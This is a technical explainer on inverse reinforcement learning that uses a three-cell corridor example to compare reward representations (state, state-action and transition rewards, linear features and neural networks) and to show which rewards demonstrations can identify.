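# How Inverse Reinforcement Learning Represents Rewards: States, Actions, Transitions, Trees and Distributions

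## What inverse reinforcement learning infers and why the form of the reward must be chosen

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent is trying to achieve, expressed as a reward function, from a record of its behaviour. A reward function attaches a number to situations or actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes this function and an algorithm looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL is useful when a task is easy to demonstrate but hard to score. Abbeel and Ng (2004) used driving as their example in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They could drive competently, but did not believe they could write down how a good driver weighs following distance against speed, pedestrians and lane changes.

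*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) traces inverse reinforcement learning to Kalman's 1964 work on inverse optimal control, and credits Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) with bringing the problem into reinforcement learning. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to build agents that behave well in some domain. They also expected a learned reward to transfer to new situations better than a copy of the behaviour. For example, a learned habit of turning left at the second junction is useless once the junction moves, but a reward for reaching the station still applies. How well a learned reward transfers depends a good deal on how its designer chose to represent it.

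### The decision problem and a three-cell corridor

Most work on IRL describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function R, and dynamics P(s'|s,a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s'. It also has a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes a reward t steps away count γ^t times as much as the same reward now. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state.

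Two quantities measure how good a policy is. The value V(s) is the discounted sum of rewards that the agent can expect from state s onwards. Q(s,a) is the same sum when the agent first takes action a and only then follows the policy. An asterisk marks the values of an optimal policy, one that no other policy beats in any state. For a reward that depends on the state, they satisfy

V*(s) = max over a of Q*(s,a)

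Q*(s,a) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V*(s'), summing over next states s'.

For example, an agent might move along a corridor of three cells, numbered 1, 2 and 3. It can go left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. It earns a reward of 1 for each step it spends in cell 3 and nothing elsewhere. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

An agent in cell 3 that keeps going right stays there forever and collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. From cell 2, it takes one step without reward to reach cell 3, so V*(2) = 0.9 × 10 = 9. The same reasoning gives V*(1) = 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Going left from cell 2 puts the agent in cell 1, so Q*(2,left) = 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29, compared with Q*(2,right) = 9.

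### What is given, what is missing, and who the expert is

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines IRL as the problem of finding the reward that best explains an expert's demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and actions. "Expert" here means only the agent that produced the demonstrations. The learner has these demonstrations and the MDP without its reward R. In the classical version, it also knows the dynamics.

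To decide which reward best explains an expert's behavior, we must first assume how an expert with a given reward would act. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) describes three common assumptions. The simplest is that the expert acts optimally. In the corridor, an optimal expert always goes right, so a single recorded step to the left would refute the assumption. The other two assumptions allow for mistakes.

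A Boltzmann expert picks action a with probability proportional to exp(β Q*(s,a)), where β sets how reliable the expert is. At β = 0 the expert chooses uniformly at random, and as β grows the best action takes nearly all the probability. (Lazzati and Metelli put 1/β in the exponent, so a larger β in their notation means a less reliable expert.) The expert also makes large mistakes less often than small ones. A step left has a Q* value 1.71 below that of the best action in cell 2 but only 0.81 below it in cell 1, so the expert errs more often in cell 1.

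A soft-optimal policy, by contrast, is random because it maximises the expected discounted sum of reward plus entropy, which measures how unpredictable its action choices are. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive its action probabilities as exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)). The values obey the equations above, except that V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a), summed over actions, replaces the maximum. This "soft" maximum depends on the values of all the actions, not only the best one. The weight on the entropy term, here 1, corresponds to 1/β for the Boltzmann expert.

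The two noisy experts are easy to confuse, since both use an exponential of a Q-value. The Boltzmann expert computes its values as if it would act perfectly from the next step on, and then errs anyway. The soft-optimal policy has its future randomness built into its values. Solving both for the corridor gives similar but not identical behaviour:

| Cell | V* | Q*(left) | Q*(right) | Boltzmann expert goes right (β = 1) | Soft-optimal policy goes right |
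|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.1 | 7.29 | 8.1 | 69% | 67% |
| 2 | 9 | 7.29 | 9 | 85% | 85% |
| 3 | 10 | 9.1 | 10 | 71% | 74% |

The gap in cell 3 arises because leaving the rewarded cell is worse for an agent that will take longer to get back.

### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

Suppose the expert is optimal and always goes right, and suppose the learner has seen this in every cell. Which rewards could be behind it? Ng and Russell proved an exact condition for rewards that depend on the state, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* reproduces: for every alternative action a, the vector (P₁ − P_a)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R must have no negative entry, where P₁ is the transition matrix of the expert's action and P_a that of the alternative. In plain terms, the expert's action must lead somewhere at least as good as any other action does. For the corridor, writing r1, r2 and r3 for the three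 rewards, this comes to three inequalities:

- in cell 1, 0.1 r2 + 0.9 r3 ≥ r1
- in cell 2, 1.9 r3 ≥ r1 + 0.9 r2
- in cell 3, r3 ≥ r2.

The true reward (0, 0, 1) passes. The reward (0, 0.5, 1) also passes, and describes an expert who likes each cell better than the last. So does (−1, 0, 0), which describes an expert who has no interest in cell 3 and only wants to avoid cell 1. Even (0, 0, 0) passes, because it gives every policy the same score, which makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. Ng and Russell noted this in 2000, and it has been the textbook example of the difficulty since.

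*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains why no algorithm can rule out the zero reward from behaviour alone. An agent with zero reward cares about nothing, so it may behave in any way, including exactly like an agent that cares about cell 3. An algorithm that always recognised the indifferent agent would therefore misidentify the other one.

Ng and Russell's own remedy was to add preferences for choosing among the rewards that pass the test. They looked for a reward that separates the expert's action from the next-best action by as much as possible, with every entry kept within a fixed bound and a penalty on the total size of the entries. This is a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. In the corridor, with entries between −1 and 1, the solution depends on the penalty coefficient. A coefficient between 1.8 and 3.42 gives exactly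 (0, 0, 1), the true reward. A coefficient slightly below 1.8 gives (−1, 0, 1), and one above 3.42 gives all zeros. The demonstrations are the same in each case, so recovering the true reward depends as much on the penalty as on the data.

Noisy experts narrow down the possible rewards somewhat. Under a zero reward, both the Boltzmann expert and the soft-optimal policy would go left half the time, so an expert who goes right 85% of the time in cell 2 rules out that reward. But many other rewards still fit the expert's behavior. The rewards (5, 5, 6) produce the same choices as (0, 0, 1), because the agent gets the extra 5 whatever it does. A reward of 2 in cell 3 with β = 0.5 also produces the same choices as a reward of 1 with β = 1. Lazzati and Metelli note that none of the three assumptions about the expert determines a unique reward, even when the learner knows the expert's policy exactly.

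Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Gleave and Toyer point to changes of scale and to potential shaping, a way of adding to the reward that never alters the optimal policy. Other differences between rewards do alter the optimal policy, though perhaps only in states that the demonstrations never visit. For example, the expert who seeks cell 3 and the expert who avoids cell 1 would behave differently if there were a fourth cell.

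### Two separate choices

So the learner has to restrict the rewards it will consider, and this restriction partly determines which reward it infers. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, presents the standard IRL algorithms as different ways of adding structure or an optimisation criterion to resolve the ambiguity. Designers make two decisions here that the literature often treats as one.

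One choice is what the reward may depend on. Arora and Doshi list the options as the current state, the state and the action, or the whole transition including the next state. In the corridor, a reward on states has three entries to learn. A reward on state-action pairs has six, and could describe an expert who dislikes walking left anywhere in the corridor.

The other concerns the functional form, the rule that turns those inputs into a number. A plain table with one entry per state works for three cells but fails for a robot arm, where the learner will almost never see the same state twice and so needs a rule that also covers states it has not seen. Arora and Doshi list weighted sums of features, neural networks and probability distributions over many candidate rewards as the common forms, and regression trees are another option. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rusu, 2026)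 introduces a newer form, which computes the reward from the distance, in a curved space, between a state's features and a learned reference point. For people walking around a museum room, the method found rewards that depended on combinations of exhibits and not just on the distance to each one separately.

The decisions are largely independent. Abbeel and Ng wrote their method for rewards on states and noted in a footnote that state-action rewards pose no additional difficulty, because the features can take the action as another input.

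### The weighted sum of features

The oldest practical form is linear. A designer picks k features φ(s), each a number describing the state, such as whether the car has just collided or whether it is in the middle lane. The reward is their weighted sum, R(s) = w·φ(s), and the algorithm learns only the weights w.

What made this form so productive is a short piece of algebra. The value of a policy is the expected discounted sum of w·φ(s) along its path. Since w is constant, it comes out of the sum:

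value of π = w·μ(π), where μ(π) = E[Σ γ^t φ(s_t)].

The vector μ(π) holds the policy's feature expectations, which are the expected discounted totals of each feature under that policy. In the corridor, the features can be three indicators, one per cell. An agent that starts in cell 1 and always goes right has μ = (1, 0.9, 8.1). Its dot product with the true weights (0, 0, 1) is 8.1, the value found earlier.

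The feature expectations do not involve the reward, so a learner can estimate the expert's by averaging over demonstrations. If the learner finds a policy whose feature expectations are within a distance ε of the expert's, that policy earns a reward within ε of the expert's under any weight vector of length at most 1. This includes the true weight vector, so the learner does not need to know it.

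Abbeel and Ng turned this into an algorithm. It starts with an arbitrary policy and finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. It then solves the MDP for those weights, adds the resulting policy to the others and repeats until the margin drops below ε. They proved that the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to k, and that 2k/(ε(1−γ))² × log(2k/δ) demonstrations are enough to succeed with probability 1 − δ. For three features, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 2,900 demonstrations. This is a worst-case guarantee, and a corridor probably needs far fewer. Importantly, the formula does not depend on the number of states, which can be much larger than the number of features. One of their test grids had 16,384 cells and only 64 features.

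The guarantee covers behaviour, and Abbeel and Ng state that their algorithm need not recover the expert's reward. Many weight vectors lead to policies with the same feature expectations. The maximum causal entropy method, which Gleave and Toyer describe as the most popular formulation of IRL, resolves this ambiguity by choosing, among all policies that match the expert's feature expectations, the one whose actions are most random. Solving this optimisation problem gives the soft-optimal policy, and the multipliers that enforce the matching act as the reward weights w. Learning alternates between solving for the soft-optimal policy under the current weights and updating those weights, raising the weight of each feature that the expert accumulates more of than this policy does and lowering the others.

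The drawback of the linear form is that somebody has to supply the right features. Suppose the corridor's only feature is position, with values 0, 0.5 and 1. No weight on position gives the true reward (0, 0, 1), and the closest fit is (0, 1/3, 2/3). This fitted reward still sends the agent right, so the error does no harm here. Abbeel and Ng showed more generally that the loss in performance is at most proportional to the largest error in the fit. But if the expert prefers cell 2, in the middle, no weight on position can capture that preference, because a positive weight sends the learner to one end of the corridor and a negative weight sends it to the other.

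According to *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026), Ng and Russell dealt with such non-linearities by putting them into the features, for instance by adding an indicator for cell 2. This works if the designer knows what to add. The feature lists in early robotics papers suggest that this can take a lot of knowledge. For example, *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) mentions a table-tennis system that used the distance from the ball to the opponent's elbow.

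### The neural network

A neural network can learn the combinations of features itself. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the weighted sum with r = g(f, θ), where f is the feature vector of a state and θ are the network's parameters. The training signal barely changes from the linear method. For each state, the learner subtracts the expected visit frequency under its current policy from the expert's visit frequency, then backpropagates the difference through the network. This raises rewards where the expert goes more often than expected under the policy. A network with a single linear layer reduces to the older linear method.

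The most telling test was Binaryworld, a grid in which every cell is randomly red or blue. The features of a cell are the nine colours in its three-by-three neighbourhood. The reward is positive if exactly four of the nine are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. No weighted sum of the nine colours can produce this, because turning a given cell blue always changes the sum by the same amount, whereas the reward rises with the fourth blue cell and falls with the fifth. The network recovered the pattern accurately from 128 demonstrations, while the linear method did not. Binaryworld is a toy problem built with a structure that linear rewards cannot represent, so it shows that the limitation exists but not how often it matters.

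On an easier benchmark, the network needed more demonstrations than a Gaussian-process method to reach the same accuracy, and it overfitted slightly more when Wulfmeier and colleagues added irrelevant features. Learning from raw maps, with no prepared features, required even more data.

Finn and colleagues trained networks directly on a robot's state, without hand-made features. The networks learned a cost, which is a reward with its sign reversed. Many costs can explain the same demonstrations, and a network lacks the structure that hand-made features provide, so training can produce a strange cost. To address this, they added two regularisation terms, penalties that favour simpler costs. The earlier methods, linear or not, also solve an entire MDP each time the reward changes, which is impractical for a real arm with unknown dynamics. Finn and colleagues instead improved the policy gradually,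 updating the cost along the way with reweighted trajectories from the policy. Using this method, a PR2 robot learned to place a dish gently in a rack.

With a non-linear reward, matching feature expectations also no longer guarantees matching performance, because value is no longer a weighted sum of features. Gleave and Toyer show that the training procedure still makes sense as maximum likelihood estimation, which searches for the reward under which the demonstrations are most probable. But the original entropy argument for the procedure no longer applies, and they rely instead on the observation that it seems to work well in practice.

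Neural networks have not replaced linear rewards. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) still assumes a weighted sum, partly because people can read the weights and partly because its method collects preferences to narrow down a region of possible weight vectors, which makes geometric sense only when the reward is linear. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also proves its statistical guarantees for linear rewards, but allows the features to be representations from a pretrained model. The learning problem is still linear with such features, but people can interpret the weights only as well as they can interpret the features.

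## Rewards on states, on state-action pairs and on transitions: definitions and conversions

A step in a Markov decision process has three parts: the state s the agent is in, the action a it takes, and the state s' it ends up in. A state-only reward R(s) depends only on s, a state-action reward R(s,a) depends on s and a, and a transition reward R(s,a,s') depends on all three. With |S| states and |A| actions, tables of these rewards have |S|, |S||A| and |S|²|A| entries, respectively. For the corridor, which has three cells and two actions, the tables have 3, 6 and 18 entries.

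Twelve of those 18 entries describe moves that never happen, such as going right from cell 1 and landing in cell 3. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call these impossible transitions. The rewards assigned to them can take any value without affecting the reward an agent receives. Only the other six entries matter, and a state-action reward also has six. The third argument, the next state, adds information only when the same action in the same state can lead to more than one next state.

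Each form suits a different kind of preference. A state-only reward suits an expert who wants to be somewhere, such as cell 3 or the right-hand lane. R(s,a) suits effort, because throwing a ball takes the same energy whether or not it goes in. R(s,a,s') suits events such as a collision or a sale, which depend on how the step turned out. In *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018) used rewards of this last kind in a version of Pac-Man, where eating a dot earns 10 points. In their textbook *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes*, Puterman and Chan (2022) say the choice between the last two forms depends on the application, since one of them usually describes it better.

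Converting a smaller reward table to a larger one only requires copying values. For example, to write R(s) as a state-action reward, a designer gives every action in a state that state's reward. Going from a larger table to a smaller one takes more work, and each such conversion has conditions.

### Folding the outcome into the action

With a transition reward, the Q-value of an action averages over the states it might lead to:

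Q(s,a) = Σ P(s'|s,a) [R(s,a,s') + γV(s')], summing over next states s'.

The reward enters this equation only through its own average over outcomes, so that average can replace it:

r(s,a) = Σ P(s'|s,a) R(s,a,s').

The equation then becomes Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s'). The rest is unchanged, so every policy has the same value under r as under R. Puterman and Chan give this identity for any criterion based on expected rewards. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) defines r(s,a) as a mean from the start, so it doesn't show the conversion.

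Suppose the corridor floor becomes slippery, so that going right from cell 2 succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent in cell 2. The agent receives a reward of 5 for arriving in cell 3 and 0 for a failed attempt. Averaging over the two outcomes gives the state-action reward r(2,right) = 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4. The agent's expected total reward is the same whether it receives 4 for every attempt or 5 for every success.

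The number 4 is the product of a preference (5 for arriving) and a fact about the floor (a 0.8 probability of success). If the floor gets worse and that probability drops to 0.5, the correct folded reward is 2.5, but a table computed earlier still contains 4. The transition reward doesn't need to be recomputed, because it is still 5 for arriving.

Nor can anyone work back from the 4 to the 5, because many transition rewards fold to the same number:

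| Reward on success | Reward on failure | Folded, success probability 0.8 | Folded, success probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0 | 20 | 4 | 10 |

The first row rewards the agent for arriving, the second for trying, and the third for slipping. All three rewards give the same Q-values on the original floor. The optimal, Boltzmann and soft-optimal experts all choose actions from such values, so demonstrations on that floor cannot distinguish the three rewards.

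Skalse and colleagues call a change from one row to another an S'-redistribution. They prove that wherever an action's transition probabilities change, some transition reward keeps the old folded value under the old dynamics and has any chosen folded value under the new ones. With two outcomes, finding this reward means solving two equations in two unknowns. For example, a folded value of 4 on the old floor and −10 on the new one requires a reward of about 13.3 on success and −33.3 on failure.

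### When the average is not enough

Folding preserves the expected total reward but not its spread. Ma and Yu (2016), in *Transition-based versus State-based Reward Functions for MDPs with Value-at-Risk*, use the example of a shop that can hold two units of stock to show how much this can matter. The shop starts empty and trades for two periods. Placing an order costs 4, plus 2 per unit. Each sale brings in 8, and each unit left at the end is worth 1. In each period, customers want zero, one or two units, with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25.

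If the owner orders two units at the start, the first period ends with a loss of 8, no gain or loss, or a gain of 8, depending on sales. The folded reward for this order is always 0. For an owner who wants the highest expected total, the two versions of the problem have the same best policy and expected total. But an owner with a bill to pay might want the best chance of ending above 7.5. The best policy achieves this with probability 0.69 under the true rewards, while the calculation with folded rewards gives 0.25.

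The two versions also differ in which runs end well. In the folded version, the owner ends above 7.5 exactly when nobody buys anything in the first period. The order then appears to have cost nothing, and the shop enters the second period with full shelves. In reality, an owner who sells nothing in the first period has lost 8 by that point, and ends above 7.5 only if both units sell in the second.

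*A General Perspective on Objectives of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also notes that some criteria require the unfolded reward. Most IRL methods assume an expert who maximises an expected total, so folding does them no harm. One exception is a proposal by Majumdar and colleagues, mentioned in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023), that the expert may be minimising a measure of risk rather than an average cost. A designer who suspects that an expert does this should keep the transition reward.

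### Paying on arrival or paying for being there

Some papers reward the agent for the state it is in, R(s), and others for the state it reaches, R(s'). The second is a transition reward that ignores its first two arguments. The two conventions are nearly the same. Over an unending path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, arrival rewards add up to

R(s₁) + γR(s₂) + γ²R(s₃) + … = (1/γ) × [R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … − R(s₀)].

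The bracket is the total under the current-state convention minus the reward of the starting state. The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so both conventions rank policies in the same order. In the corridor, an agent that starts in cell 1 and always goes right earns 8.1 under the current-state convention. Under the arrival convention it earns 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, which is 8.1/0.9.

The factor 1/γ changes the behavior of a noisy expert but not of an optimal one. Under the arrival convention, the gap in value between going right and going left in cell 2 grows from 1.71 to 1.9, so a Boltzmann expert with β = 1 goes right 87% of the time instead of 85%. Multiplying the arrival reward by γ removes the discrepancy. This also follows from potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to a reward for some function Φ of the state. Choosing Φ = R turns R(s) into γR(s').

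If the agent collects R(s) only in states where it still has an action to take, it never collects the reward of a goal that ends the episode. Under the arrival convention, it does collect that reward. Someone who moves a learned reward between programs that use different conventions could therefore lose its most important entry, the reward for the goal.

Folding an arrival reward can also make it misleading. Suppose arriving in cell 3 gives a reward of 1. In the original corridor, where every move succeeds, the folded table has a 1 for going right from cells 2 and 3 and a 0 in its other four entries. This could suggest that the expert prefers going right in those two cells, when the expert's only preference is for cell 3.

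### Storing the past in the state

A state-action reward can become a state-only reward if the state includes the agent's last action. Suppose an expert receives 1 for each step in cell 3, as before, but also loses 0.5 for each step left. Let each new state consist of a cell and the last action. The state-only reward is then 1 in cell 3 and 0 elsewhere, minus 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 whenever the last action was left. The penalty now comes one step later, and dividing it by γ = 0.9 offsets the extra discounting, so every path has the same discounted total as before.

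This conversion enlarges the state space. Combining three cells with two possible last actions gives six states, and the agent also needs three starting states in which it has not yet acted, so the corridor grows from three states to nine. The reward table is no simpler, because the information about actions has only moved from one argument to another.

Storing the last action is enough here because a step left has the same penalty everywhere. If the expert instead minded leaving cell 2 for cell 1 but not bumping into the wall in cell 1, the state would also have to contain the previous cell, because both moves end in cell 1 with "left" as the last action. The state would then describe a whole transition, so the same method works for any R(s,a,s'). Ma and Yu (2018), in *State-Augmentation Transformations for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, construct states this way, with the same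 extra starting states and the same correction by 1/γ. If the reward is random, they store its value in the state too. Unlike folding, their construction preserves the whole distribution of total reward, so it is also safe for the cautious shop owner.

In large problems, this greatly increases the number of states. A grid of 16,384 cells with four actions has about 65,000 states if each state includes the last action, and over a billion if each includes a full transition, although most of those transitions are impossible and a program can leave them out. The agent's behaviour need not become more complicated, because the best action still depends only on the current cell.

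Busa (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning Exercises*, works through another conversion, which Russell and Norvig set as an exercise in their AI textbook. It adds a waypoint state between s and s' for each possible transition. Taking action a in s gives no reward and moves the agent to the waypoint, where the only available action gives the reward and moves the agent to s'. Each original step now takes two, so the discount factor becomes √γ and the reward becomes R(s,a,s')/√γ. For γ = 0.9, a reward of 5 becomes about 5.27. Because each waypoint has only one action, its reward depends on the waypoint alone, so this conversion also produces a state-only reward.

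Designers often do something similar by hand. A collision is an event, but a state-only reward can penalise it through a feature that records whether the car has just collided, like the one in Abbeel and Ng's driving task.

### What no state-only reward can express

Without such additions, no state-only reward can explain why an expert prefers one of two actions that have the same transition probabilities in a state. R(s) adds the same amount to the Q-value of every action in s, so the Q-values of two actions can differ only if their transition probabilities differ.

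Suppose the corridor has a third action, standing still. In cell 3, standing still and pushing right against the wall both leave the agent in cell 3. The expert almost always stands still, presumably because pushing is tiring, but the two actions have the same value under any R(s).

How much this matters depends on the assumed expert. An optimal expert may break ties in any way, so a state-only reward is consistent with the habit but doesn't explain it. A Boltzmann expert or a soft-optimal policy must choose tied actions equally often. If the expert stands still in 95 of every 100 cases where it either stands still or pushes, no R(s) fits. A state-action reward can fit. With β = 1, making the reward for pushing log(95/5) ≈ 2.94 lower than the reward for standing still gives exactly these odds.

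The difficulty remains even when the two actions differ slightly. Suppose pushing against the wall makes the agent bounce back to cell 2 one time in a hundred. A state-only reward can now favour standing still, but only if it makes cell 3 much more valuable than cell 2. The gap between the two Q-values is 0.9 × 0.01 × (V(3) − V(2)), so for the gap to reach 2.94, V(3) must exceed V(2) by about 327. Under the true reward in the original corridor, they differ by 1. If the learner gets this difference by raising the reward in cell 3, the fitted Boltzmann expert will practically never step left from cell 2, even if the real expert sometimes does. So a learner restricted to R(s) may fit a small dislike of effort by greatly exaggerating how much the expert cares about its position.

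### Why papers switch conventions, and when it is safe

Papers switch between the three forms with little comment. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) treats them together, since none depends on history before the current step. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020), Brown, Coleman and colleagues use R(s) and say their approach "extends naturally" to the other two. Terminology also varies. Ma and Yu call R(s,a) "state-based", which is easy to mistake for R(s).

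As long as the dynamics stay the same, a reward that also depends on the next state can be averaged over next states to give a reward on state-action pairs, without changing what the agent optimises. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that the expected reward of each action is appropriate to model for decision-making, because an agent can influence its environment only through its actions. This form is also mathematically convenient. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour write the reward as a vector of |S||A| numbers. With no entropy term, a policy's value is the dot product of this vector with the policy's feature expectations, where each state-action pair has its own indicator feature.

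The full transition form is useful when the dynamics may vary. For example, *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) uses R(s,a,s') and defines equivalence so that equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies under any dynamics. A folded reward would suit that comparison poorly because it already depends on one particular set of transition probabilities.

Replacing a transition reward with its folded version, the expected reward for each state-action pair, is harmless if the dynamics are fixed, the agent maximises an expected total, and only the resulting behaviour matters. Replacing it with a state-only reward also requires either that the reward not depend on the action or the next state, or that the state include enough of the past to recover the missing information.

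In IRL, the second condition can be hard to meet. Skalse and colleagues consider the choice of arguments "usually a formality" for someone specifying a task, who can add whatever states the reward needs. Someone explaining recorded behaviour may have no data about those states. If a camera recorded only which cell the corridor agent was in, the learner cannot add the last action to the state in cell 3, because pushing and standing still look the same on film. Choosing R(s) then means assuming that the expert does not care about the difference. Brown and colleagues still see advantages in state-only rewards, one of which concerns changes in the dynamics.

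## What demonstrations can determine under each kind of reward

A smaller reward table has fewer numbers to learn, but demonstrations may not determine them, and more data does not always help. An observer who watches an expert for long enough can estimate its policy by counting how often it picks each action in each state, and can estimate the dynamics in the same way. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) therefore assumes that the observer knows the policy and the dynamics exactly, and examines which rewards are consistent with both. The reward is identifiable if the remaining candidates differ only in harmless ways, such as by an added constant.

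### Potential shaping

Much of the ambiguity comes from potential shaping, the addition of γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for each step. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this preserves the optimal policies for any function Φ and any dynamics. To see why, add up the extra rewards along a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

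Each positive term cancels the negative term in the next bracket. After T steps, only −Φ(s₀) and γ^T Φ(s_T) remain, and the second shrinks to zero as T grows. So the value of every policy from s₀ changes by the same amount. The Q-values of all actions in a state also shift equally, so Boltzmann and soft-optimal experts don't change their behavior either.

In the corridor, let Φ be the cell number. The new reward adds 0.8 for moving right from cell 1 and 0.7 for moving right from cell 2, and it subtracts 1.1 for moving left from cell 2. This doesn't mean the expert enjoys walking right, because for an agent that starts in cell 1, the extra rewards have the same discounted total whether it always goes right or always goes left. If it always goes right, it loses 0.3 on every step it spends pushing against the wall in cell 3, so its extra rewards come to 0.8 + 0.63 − 2.43 = −1. If it always goes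 left, it stays in cell 1 and loses 0.1 per step, which also comes to −1.

According to *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, any change to the reward other than shaping and multiplication by a positive number can make the resulting policy suboptimal under the original reward, unless one assumes more about the environment. In a single known environment, more changes can be harmless.

Adding a constant c to every reward is a special case of shaping only if the process never ends. With γ = 0.9, for example, setting Φ to −10c in every state adds −9c + 10c = c to each step. When episodes can end, Skalse and colleagues require Φ to be zero in terminal states, which rules out any nonzero constant Φ. Otherwise, the leftover term γ^T Φ(s_T) would depend on when and where the episode stopped.

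Suppose stepping right from cell 2 ends the episode with a reward of 1, and all other rewards are 0. The best plan is then to leave at once. If we add c to the reward for every step, leaving from cell 2 earns 1 + c and wandering forever earns 10c, so the agent does best never to leave when c is above 1/9. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of work on how people choose routes and activities, accordingly treats constant shifts as harmless only when the horizon is fixed or something else controls the episode length. When the constant does affect behaviour, the learner can infer something about it from a noisy expert's behaviour, provided the learner knows that nothing follows the end of an episode.

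### State-action rewards leave one free number per state

For a soft-optimal policy at temperature 1 (an entropy weight of 1), it is possible to write down every state-action reward that fits. The policy satisfies log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), and Q(s,a) is r(s,a) + γE[V(s')], where the expectation is over next states. Rearranging gives

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s')].

The observer knows π and the dynamics but not V. Cao and colleagues proved that any function v of the state can take V's place:

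r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')].

To check this, we can add γE[v(s')] to both sides, which makes the right-hand side log π(a|s) + v(s). The log of the sum of its exponentials over actions is v(s), because the probabilities add up to 1. So v satisfies the equation that defines the soft values. That equation has only one solution, and the resulting policy is π.

Three choices of v for the soft-optimal expert in the corridor give three very different tables, all of which lead to exactly the same behaviour:

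| Cell and action | v = (0, 0, 0) | v = (0, 0, 5) | v = (11.12, 11.91, 13.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, left | −1.11 | −1.11 | 0 |
| 1, right | −0.40 | −0.40 | 0 |
| 2, left | −1.90 | −1.90 | 0 |
| 2, right | −0.16 | −4.66 | 0 |
| 3, left | −1.34 | 3.66 | 1 |
| 3, right | −0.31 | 0.19 | 1 |

The last column is the true reward. In the first column, each reward is the log of the action's probability, so an agent that ignored future rewards would act the same way as the expert. In the middle column, stepping from cell 2 to cell 3 has a penalty of 4.66, but the expert still does it 85% of the time because of the rewards it can collect afterwards.

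There are |S||A| unknown rewards, but the action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy gives only |S|(|A| − 1) independent constraints. That leaves |S| free numbers, or three out of six for the corridor. Changing v by some amount Δ(s) is potential shaping with Φ = −Δ, averaged over next states, so shaping accounts for all of the remaining ambiguity. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits this result to Magnac and Thesmar's 2002 work on dynamic discrete choice, the econometric counterpart of IRL. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends it to general state and action spaces, including continuous ones, where the reward may also vary freely on sets of states and actions that the expert never visits.

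The result depends heavily on the kind of noise. If the expert is optimal, the observer learns which actions are best but not by how much. Skalse and colleagues show that any state values, combined with any positive penalties for the actions the expert avoids, then fit the demonstrations. In the corridor, this leaves three state values free and three penalties known only to be positive.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that even some noisy experts reveal less about the reward than the soft-optimal expert does. In their example, an agent with a single state chooses between two actions that earn 0 and 2. With the usual entropy term, it picks the better action 88% of the time, and an observer can recover the gap of 2 from the odds. If a penalty on the squared probabilities replaces the entropy term, the agent picks the better action every time for any gap of 1 or more, so an observer can't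 tell that the gap is 2.

A hard limit on behaviour has a similar effect. If a safety rule caps the probability of the better action at 75%, the expert with the entropy term chooses it exactly 75% of the time. An observer who doesn't know about the rule would infer a gap of log 3, or about 1.1, but one who knows about it can conclude only that the gap is at least that large.

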